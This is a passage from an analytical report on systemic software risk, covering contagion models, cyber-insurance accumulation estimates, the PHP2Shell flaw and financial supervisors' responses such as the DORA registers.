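|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes | Yes | No | 15 |
| Hospital | Yes | No | Yes | 45 |
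| Water utility | Yes | No | No | 30 |
| Airline | No | Yes | No | 10 |

The bank, the hospital and the utility all use component A, so each pair among them has an overlap of one. The bank and the airline share B. The airline shares no components with the hospital or the utility. The losses below assume that a failed component stops the whole service of everyone who uses it.

| Failed component | Pairs that share it | Organisations that fail | Service value lost |
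|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 45 |

The order is A, B, C by number of organisations, but A, C, B by service value, because losing the hospital alone does more harm than losing the bank and the airline together. Someone who measured harm in money might give the bank 50 points, the hospital and the airline 20 each, and the utility 10. A would then score 80, B 70 and C 20, which would put B second again. A health minister could not ignore C, but a regulator who cares only about correlated failure could, because C involves only one organisation.

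So far this is a pure common-cause model. Now suppose the hospital can't do 40% of its work without running water, so the utility's impact on it is 0.4. If the utility alone fails, one DebtRank step gives the hospital's distress as

min(1, 0 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.4

That costs another 18 points (0.4 × 45). The utility's DebtRank is 0.18, and the total loss is 48 points instead of 30.

If A fails everywhere, the same step changes nothing, because the hospital is already at 1, the maximum, and the loss stays at 90. Contagion matters more when some organisations don't have the flaw. If the hospital has repaired A but the bank and the utility haven't, the direct loss is 45 points, and the water shortage adds 18. The repair still saves 27 of the hospital's 45 points, but the hospital's manager can't save the other 18 by maintaining the hospital's own software.

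The overlap model therefore needs to run first and DebtRank second. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with a real list of organisations and their components. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of these models, discusses overlapping portfolios only in terms of banks and investments. The recent software studies by Niu and colleagues and by Tsakpinis and colleagues do not go beyond packages.

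### Developers who leave

The closest software counterpart to DebtRank comes from Schueller and Wachs, who simulated what would happen to Rust libraries if a developer stopped working on them. They give each library a chance of failure

F = 1 − √(c × d)

where c is the share of its contributors who are still active, weighted by how many changes each made, and d is the share of its direct dependencies that still work. A partly impaired dependency counts as a fraction.

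If our two volunteers do equal work and one leaves, the library's chance of failure is 29%. If the image package depends only on that library and keeps all its own developers, its chance is 16%. The document package, one level up, has an 8% chance. The risk roughly halves at each level because active developers can partly compensate for a weakened dependency.

Schueller and Wachs modeled systemic risk among Rust libraries using the dependencies between them on 1 January 2022 and a year of code changes and downloads. They removed each contributor in turn, let the damage spread until it settled, and weighted the result by downloads. Ten developers accounted for 43% of the total risk. They also ranked the libraries by how far the total risk fell when each one was made immune to failure, and the top ten accounted for 22%.

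They also simulated adding one developer to each of the top-ranked libraries. The table shows how much this reduced the total risk, averaged over programmes of every size up to the one shown.

| How they ranked the libraries | Up to 10 developers added | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk when the library is immune | 14.8% | 45.3% | 84.9% |
| Downloads | 6.5% | 43.7% | 83.4% |
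| Direct and indirect dependents | 11.2% | 28.0% | 66.3% |
| GitHub stars | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| Random choice | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

As with Tsakpinis and colleagues' model, the measure of success favours the model's own ranking. Downloads do well partly because the risk is weighted by downloads. The failure of GitHub stars is more informative, since many sponsors find projects through stars. For a large programme, plain download counts would be almost as good as the full simulation.

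The simulation does not cover security flaws, and its formula would suit them badly. If the bed program passes an attacker's image to the unpacking library, it inherits the flaw in full, however many levels lie between them. Like PageRank, the formula also dilutes a single flaw among many dependencies. If one dependency out of 20 is flawed, d is 0.95 and the chance of failure is only about 3%. Schueller and Wachs say that other formulas may suit other problems, so a researcher could use the worst dependency instead of the average. Their own formula fits slow neglect better, and it partly fits the case of left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package that caused failures around the web when its developer removed it from npm in 2016.

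The model has had one very loose real-world test. Mozilla employed many of Rust's core developers and laid off many of them in the summer of 2020. Schueller and Wachs write that Rust seems to have withstood the layoffs. The model doesn't allow for other people taking over a library, so it probably overstates cascades.

### A day without payments

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) applied similar reasoning to a cyberattack. They had records of every payment made in 2018 through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, which handled about $2.8 trillion a day. The five most active banks sent close to half of it.

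In their main scenario, an attack stops one of these five banks from sending payments for a day, although it still receives them. Eisenbach and colleagues recalculated every other bank's end-of-day reserves and called a bank impaired if its reserves were more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days.

On average, only 6% of banks were impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), gives an average asset share of 31%. The damage was concentrated in large banks because they mostly pay each other. If the attack continued, the total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

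An impaired bank in this study is short of reserves but has not necessarily failed, and the Federal Reserve could lend to it the same afternoon. This works because money is interchangeable, whereas no authority can lend a hospital working bed-management software. The scenario also assumes that the other banks keep paying as normal. When Eisenbach and colleagues let those banks hold back money to protect themselves, the impaired share rose by only about 1%, but the withheld payments could exceed 2.5 times a day's US economic output.

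The scenario closest to a shared component involves a company that provides services to many banks. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of such companies' clients and assumed that every client of one provider lost the ability to pay on the same day. For a provider with several large and medium-sized clients, banks with 60% of all assets became impaired on average. The 60% probably includes the clients themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38%. The scenario is fairly realistic. In March 2020, Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers after an apparent ransomware attack, and some customers lost access to payments.

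This calculation models the same two stages as the four-organisation example, a common cause followed by contagion, and uses real data for both. But it is a worst case, because it assumes that the attack works at every client. It also depends on client lists that regulators already had. Like Ottonello and Rizzo's database, these lists miss components that different providers share.

### Where the borrowing breaks down

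Software has no market prices and no long record of losses. CoVaR can hardly work without these, but the network models can. Brookings' *The future of financial stability and cyber risk* explains that economists who study financial stability focus on weaknesses and how damage spreads, because they can rarely predict what will trigger a crisis. By the same reasoning, a regulator can calculate what would happen if a component failed without knowing how likely the failure is. This helps someone choose which library to check first, but not an insurer, who needs the probability to set a price.

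Attackers are a harder problem because they can choose the worst target and the worst day. In the four-organisation example, a random failure causes an average loss of 53 points, but an attacker who knows the table will pick A and cause a loss of 90. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated such worst cases directly. They found that an attack during a season of heavy payments did about 11% more damage than one on an average day. An attacker who knew when the target bank would be making large payments could do 25% more, and one who knew the whole network could do 63% more. They also worked backwards from the impairment of one of the largest banks, and found that a group of small banks could together cause it on 9% of days. Modellers can therefore account for a clever attacker if their data is as detailed as the attacker's.

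Caccioli and colleagues keep each bank's portfolio fixed until the bank fails because, they argue, a crisis leaves no time to change it. Organisations can change their exposure to a software flaw within hours by installing a fix or switching something off. The simplest way to account for this is to rerun the model as they do so. If the bank and the hospital repair A within a day but the utility needs two months, the possible loss from A falls from 90 points to 48 after the first day, and 18 of those 48 now come from contagion. The overlap model is therefore most useful in the first hours after a flaw becomes public. DebtRank is most useful in the following weeks, when the remaining danger comes from organisations that are slow to repair it and that others depend on.

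No one knows, either, how well most organisations could manage without a given component or supplier, but a modeller can try the extremes. If the hospital needed no water from the utility, the utility's failure would cause a loss of 30 points. If the hospital could do nothing without that water, the loss would be 75 points. The hospital's own failure causes a loss of 45 points, so the utility is the more important of the two if the hospital would lose more than a third of its work without water. A regulator therefore only needs to find out whether the share is above a third.

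Testing the best and worst cases works less well in a large network. With 1,000 uncertain links, the two results may be too far apart to be useful. Substitutes can also change the result a great deal, as they did in Niu and colleagues' artificial networks.

### What researchers can estimate now

The inputs to these models vary widely in quality.

| Quantity | Best available source | Main weakness |
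|---|---|---|
| Which packages depend on which | Maps of package registries | No link to the organisations that run them |
| Which banks share a provider | Regulators' client lists | Components inside the products are missing |
| How fast organisations install a fix | Scans of the internet | Internal systems are invisible |
| How many outages occur on a normal day | Commercial monitors and hospital scans | The cause is often unknown |
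| Which organisations share a component | Pooled SBOMs matched with inventories | Hardly anyone has collected them |
| How much one service needs another | Trials and supervisors' exercises | Few measurements across sectors |
| The yearly chance of a usable flaw | Components chosen in advance and followed for years | Too little history, and AI is changing the rate |

A bank supervisor could start with the overlap model, since it has the client lists and would need only the main providers' SBOMs. It could then count the banks exposed to a flaw in each component and, with payment records like Fedwire's, estimate how many others would run short of money. Extending this to hospitals and utilities would take much longer, because there is no equivalent of Fedwire for water, blood tests or electricity. The supervisor could rank components by the harm their flaws might cause, but any estimate of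 the yearly probability of that harm would be mostly guesswork.

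## Insurers' loss models and financial supervisors' scenarios

Insurers have to estimate how likely many organisations are to fail together, because they sell cover against such failures. They use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of claims from one event. Financial supervisors don't have to price this risk, but they can order banks to hand over data that insurers never see.

### From shared technology to a loss curve

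An accumulation model starts with a list of technologies that many policyholders share, such as cloud providers and operating systems. CyberCube, which sells these models, calls such a technology a single point of failure in *Machine State of Mind*. The modeller works out which policyholders use each one, partly by scanning their internet-facing systems, and then assumes an event, such as a day-long outage at a cloud provider. Policy terms determine how much of the loss the insurer pays. Many policies have a waiting period, so the policyholder bears the losses from the first hours of any interruption. These periods typically last 4 to 12 hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024), an article on estimates by a broker that arranges insurance for insurers.

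Suppose 400 of an insurer's 1,000 policyholders rely on the same cloud provider. Each loses $10,000 for every hour offline, and their policies have an eight-hour waiting period. If the provider is down for ten hours, the insurer pays each of them for two hours, or $8 million in total. If it is down for 24 hours, the insurer pays for 16, or $64 million. The second outage is 2.4 times as long but costs the insurer eight times as much.

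The modeller then gives each event a yearly probability. The figures here are invented.

| Event | Chance in a year | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour cloud outage | 10% | $8 million |
| 24-hour cloud outage | 2% | $64 million |
| Mass attack through an operating-system flaw | 0.5% | $200 million |

The modeller simulates thousands of years to produce a loss curve, which gives the chance that a year's claims reach any particular amount. If these three events are independent, claims reach $64 million in about 2.5% of years and $200 million in 0.5%. The one-in-100-year loss, the largest amount that claims have at least a 1% chance of reaching, is therefore $64 million. Nobody has enough evidence to tell a 0.5% chance of the mass attack from a 1% chance, but if AI doubles the chance to 1%, the one-in-100-year loss rises to $200 million, even though each event costs the same as before.

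The models also cover few kinds of events. Moody's describes the industry's models as focused on widespread malware and on outages of important IT services, mainly in the cloud. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) points out that some vendors' models then covered only malicious events, so they excluded accidents like CrowdStrike's.

A flaw in the unpacking library could start a malware scenario, but the insurer would have to know which policyholders run the library. CyberCube has this kind of data for at least one component, PHP, which its database links to more than 600 technologies. But PHP is much easier to detect from outside than most components. IT Finanzmagazin's *Neun Tage Blindflug* (2026) reports a scan of the 50 largest banks and 50 largest insurers in the German market. The scan found more than 12,000 servers reachable from the internet and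 about 17,500 pieces of information about the software on them, fewer than 1.5 per server on average. A single Java program can contain over 100 packages, so a scan like this detects only the outermost layer of software.

### Scenarios and actual losses

*Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), by the broker Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, estimates what catastrophes would cost US cyber insurers. The two firms modelled 23 scenarios for a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of standard policies (Carrier Management, 2019). Lost business made up 92% of the insured cost of a long cloud outage, and financial firms accounted for 20% of the overall insured loss. They put the one-in-100-year loss at $14.6 billion, more than five times the size of the portfolio (CyberCube and Guy Carpenter, 2019).

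The table lists three of the scenarios, as reported in Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019), alongside estimates for real events. NotPetya was malware that hit Ukraine in 2017 and spread to multinational companies.

| Event | Insured loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: large-scale data loss | Over $22 billion | US cyber policies |
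| Scenario: data theft from a large email provider | $19 billion | US cyber policies |
| Scenario: long outage at a major cloud provider | $14.3 billion | US cyber policies |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $3 billion | Insurers' losses worldwide |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $0.3–1.5 billion | Range of early worldwide estimates |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | No total published | |

The range for insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage combines Guy Carpenter's estimate of $300 million to $1 billion with CyberCube's of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *CrowdOut event could cause $1.5bn in losses to cyber market* (2024) puts CyberCube's estimate at roughly 3% to 10% of a year's global cyber premiums. Parametrix estimated insured losses of $540 million to $1.08 billion for the Fortune 500 alone, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B,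 CyberCube Says* (2024). That is only 10% to 20% of the direct losses Parametrix estimated for those companies.

The CrowdStrike outage stopped services in many sectors but was a fairly small event for insurers, partly because many organisations recovered before their waiting periods ended and their cover began. In Tully and colleagues' scans, for example, 58% of the hospital disruptions ended within six hours. Insured losses are therefore a poor measure of how many organisations failed together.

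The figures for NotPetya disagree much more. S&P Global (2025) puts the cost to insurers at more than $3 billion, and InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks* gives $10 billion. Howden's *The July 2024 global IT outage* expected the CrowdStrike outage to cost about $1 billion, three times as much as NotPetya, which implies about $330 million for NotPetya. Howden counted only policies that explicitly cover cyber incidents, while many NotPetya claims were made under ordinary property policies. The $10 billion is probably an estimate of all the damage, insured or not. A forecast can therefore look too high or too low depending on which NotPetya total it is compared with.

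Some insurers expect much larger losses than any so far. Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* quotes a warning that a single event costing reinsurers $30 billion to $50 billion is only a matter of time. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports that the whole US cyber market, including policies from foreign insurers, brought in about $9.46 billion in premiums in 2025. Such an event would therefore cost three to five years of US premiums.

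### The claims from PHP2Shell

A week after the PHP fix, *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reported fears that claims could reach billions of dollars, more than current models allow for. But insurers had not received many claims by 4 November, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026).

According to the reinsurance broker Marsh Re, the early losses came mainly from precautionary outages (Cueto, 2026, *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers*). Whether a policy covers a shutdown the customer chose depends on its wording. A bank that closed its booking page for two days would have exceeded the usual waiting period, but it might still have no claim if its policy required an actual break-in. The models' main scenarios don't include this kind of disruption, and insurers may never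 pay for much of it.

Tiago Henriques, the chief underwriting officer of the cyber insurer Coalition, expects claims from break-ins to come later. He argues that crashing a vulnerable PHP server is easy, but gaining control of one can take weeks or months of work, and an attack built for one version and setup fails on others. Even after a break-in, the victim makes a claim only when the ransom note arrives or the stolen data turns up. OffSec, a company that sells security training, thinks the delay could be shorter because researchers already have attacks that get past the main obstacle.

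The ratings agency AM Best also expects claims to be spread over time, partly because some will go through the courts. CyberCube does not expect a single catastrophe. An insurer can use later years' premiums to help pay for 1,000 break-ins spread over three years, but it would need all the money at once if they happened in the same week. Differences between PHP servers therefore help insurers even if they only delay attackers.

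The number of claims will depend on how many servers stay vulnerable, and the estimates conflict. Moody's cited a count by the security-ratings company Bitsight in which only about a third of identifiable PHP installations ran versions that the fixes cover. VirusTotal's analysis found that at least 15% were too old for official fixes, so the protected share could be much larger than a third.

Insurers can also limit accumulation by changing their contracts. Chubb offers terms that give customers 45 days to install a fix for a published flaw. The median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to repair half of its known exploited flaws, so many customers would miss the deadline. Such terms may persuade some of them to patch faster. For the rest, the terms move the loss from the insurer to the customer, so an accumulation model would show less risk even though just as many of these customers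 could fail.

### What a mild record can prove

S&P Global describes insurers' cyber losses as typically modest and notes that the attacks of 2025 left the market mostly unscathed, though partly because insurance did not cover all the losses. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when an attack stopped its production for over a month. Guy Carpenter (2023) argues that the industry has been resilient and that its record should attract new capital. On this view, actual losses have stayed far below those forecast in years of alarming scenarios, so the models are probably too pessimistic.

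The record is much too short to support that conclusion about the rarest events. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The chance of ten quiet years falls below 5% only if the yearly probability is above about 26%. Rejecting a yearly probability of 1% at the same 5% threshold would take almost 300 quiet years. But a short record can't confirm the forecasts either, and Guy Carpenter acknowledged in its 2019 announcement that there was "very little precedent for systemic cyber loss".

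In a sponsored article in InsuranceERM, CyberCube tries to learn more from the historical record by changing the details of a past event. It argues that NotPetya would have cost more if no patch had existed, if the attackers had wanted to harm Western companies, or if they had hit a better-insured part of the US economy. Each of these changes is plausible, but someone could just as easily make NotPetya smaller by supposing that more victims had installed the available patch. The exercise shows what could happen but doesn't help estimate how often such events would occur.

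Past losses are a better test of forecasts about ordinary bad years. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* estimates a 25% chance that the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums, will rise 10 points above what insurers planned for. It puts the chance of a 20-point rise at 10% and of a 30-point rise in the low single digits. At those odds, insurers should see a 10-point rise about once every four years, so a decade of results would give some idea of whether the estimates are right. The US loss ratio rose by 4.3 points in 2025, to 53%, but that is a change from 2024 rather than from insurers' plans.

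These odds are hard to reconcile with the 2019 study. If its $2.6 billion portfolio refers to yearly premiums, a one-in-100-year loss of $14.6 billion is more than 500 points of loss ratio. Losses would then have to rise from 30 points at a probability of perhaps 2% or 3% to over 500 points at 1%. CyberCube may have revised its models since, or the newer odds may leave out the largest catastrophes.

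*AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), reports that Guy Carpenter analysts think AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that catastrophe models cover, but probably makes events more frequent and more severe. LiteLLM is a partial exception to the first point, because it is a new shared component that exists because of AI. If the analysts are otherwise right, insurers can keep their list of technologies but need new probabilities for it, and the record from before 2026 is an even weaker guide to those.

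### Who benefits from the estimates

Most of these numbers come from companies that make money from cyber insurance. CyberCube, whose *News & Insights* called the CrowdStrike outage "only a foreshock" of what could come, sells catastrophe models. Coalition, which says the PHP claims have yet to arrive, sells both insurance and a cyber risk management service.

Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* that Cyberwrite, which also sells models, found that major incidents had cost up to 140 times its benchmark for the largest insurance claims. The benchmark came from a study of nearly 70,000 claims, but Cyberwrite compared it with only 26 documented incidents. Famous incidents are bound to be expensive, so the comparison can't show how underinsured an ordinary company is. Cyberwrite nevertheless recommends that insurers base their limits on full economic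 losses, which its own models estimate.

Commercial incentives can favour low loss estimates as well as high ones. Frightening forecasts help to sell policies and models, but insurers also need investors to back those policies, and calm forecasts attract them. The broker Howden, for example, described the CrowdStrike outage as a manageable loss that vindicated the industry's growth targets. A source's commercial interest is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to adjust every estimate downwards.

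Independent checks on insurers' loss models are hard to find. The contributors to a report on accumulation by the Geneva Association (2023), an insurers' research body, include university researchers, but also people from Guy Carpenter, Kovrr, RMS and Verisk, which sell loss models or advice based on them. More usefully, Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re published a model that anyone can run without writing code. These companies also sell or arrange cyber insurance, but a sceptical reader can change the model's assumptions and see how much the estimated total loss changes.

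### What supervisors did in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August. According to the FSB (2026), the most immediate concern about advanced AI models is their effect on cyber risk. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* reports that Bailey's previous two letters focused on other subjects, such as private credit.

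PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the letter told financial firms to prepare for simultaneous failures across several firms or through shared technology. The letter also asked them to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning onto empty machines (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). That would have helped after CrowdStrike's update, and it would help after a ransomware attack. But if the attackers got in through a flaw with no fix, a bank that rebuilds from clean copies also restores the flaw.

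The FSB has no power to enforce these requests, so they matter only if national supervisors act on them. The European Central Bank (ECB) had already told banks in May to repair flaws faster, when US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). It later ordered euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the new threats. That deadline fell ten days after the PHP fix.

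In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned that advanced AI models create new weaknesses in it. Sweden's central bank and financial supervisor backed the warning and told Swedish firms to strengthen their defences (Andersen (2026), in *AI hotar finanssystemet*).

*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters. This is good evidence that many banks would struggle with a serious software flaw, but little evidence that their failures would be correlated, because the deficiencies could differ from bank to bank.

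When PHP2Shell became public, central banks monitored the threat while security agencies urged organisations to update or go offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). Some central banks faced the same decision themselves. Bangladesh Bank took its website offline on 22 October (*Bangladesh Bank shuts website as global cyber threats raise alarm*, 2026). No central bank seems to have published a count of the lenders that ran PHP or closed services because of the threat.

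Six weeks later the discussion in Europe had become more urgent. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Pressure on banks can't fix poor patching by their vendors, because a bank may meet every deadline its supervisor sets and still have to wait for a vendor to repair a component inside a product.

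Stress tests have not covered this case either. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that damaged the databases of their main systems. The exercise tested each bank's own recovery, not whether one flaw could hit many banks at once. No supervisor seems to have published a test that starts with a flaw in a shared component. The closest substitute is Eisenbach and colleagues' scenario, in which every client of one provider stops sending payments.

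### What the DORA registers record

European supervisors have unusually good data on suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and give it to their supervisors. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

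| What a supervisor might want to know | Does the register show it? |
|---|---|
| Which firms use a particular supplier | Yes |
| Which important functions depend on the supplier | Yes |
| How hard the supplier would be to replace | Yes, for important functions, in the firm's own judgement |
| Which subcontractors the supplier relies on | Yes, for important functions |
| Which components are inside the supplier's product | No |
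| What is in software the firm wrote itself | No |

The registers therefore cover suppliers but, like Eisenbach and colleagues' client lists, miss the components that different suppliers share. They don't list the two volunteers behind our unpacking library as subcontractors, because nobody has a contract with them.

PHP2Shell would have been a simple test of the registers. On 21 October a supervisor could have used them to find every bank that rented web hosting from a particular company, but not the banks that ran PHP. According to IT Finanzmagazin, the firms' own IT departments first had to work out which of their systems used PHP, and their inventories were often incomplete at the edges of their networks. The article comes from employees of companies that sell this kind of assessment, but it fits what Sugiura said about website owners in Japan.

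DORA's technical rules require each firm to track the third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in technology services that support important functions. Firms keep these records themselves, and the register has no field for them. Supervisors could probably collect this information for a few widely used components without a new law, by asking each bank whether it runs the component and in which service. The answers would be only as good as the banks' inventories, but they would link components to the organisations that use them, which maps of package registries can't do.

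No other sector seems to have an equivalent of even the existing registers. The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law, requires hospitals, water companies and energy firms to manage the risks from their suppliers, but not to file a comparable list of contracts. A European government could therefore look up which of its banks depend on the same cloud provider, but would have to ask its hospitals whether they do too.
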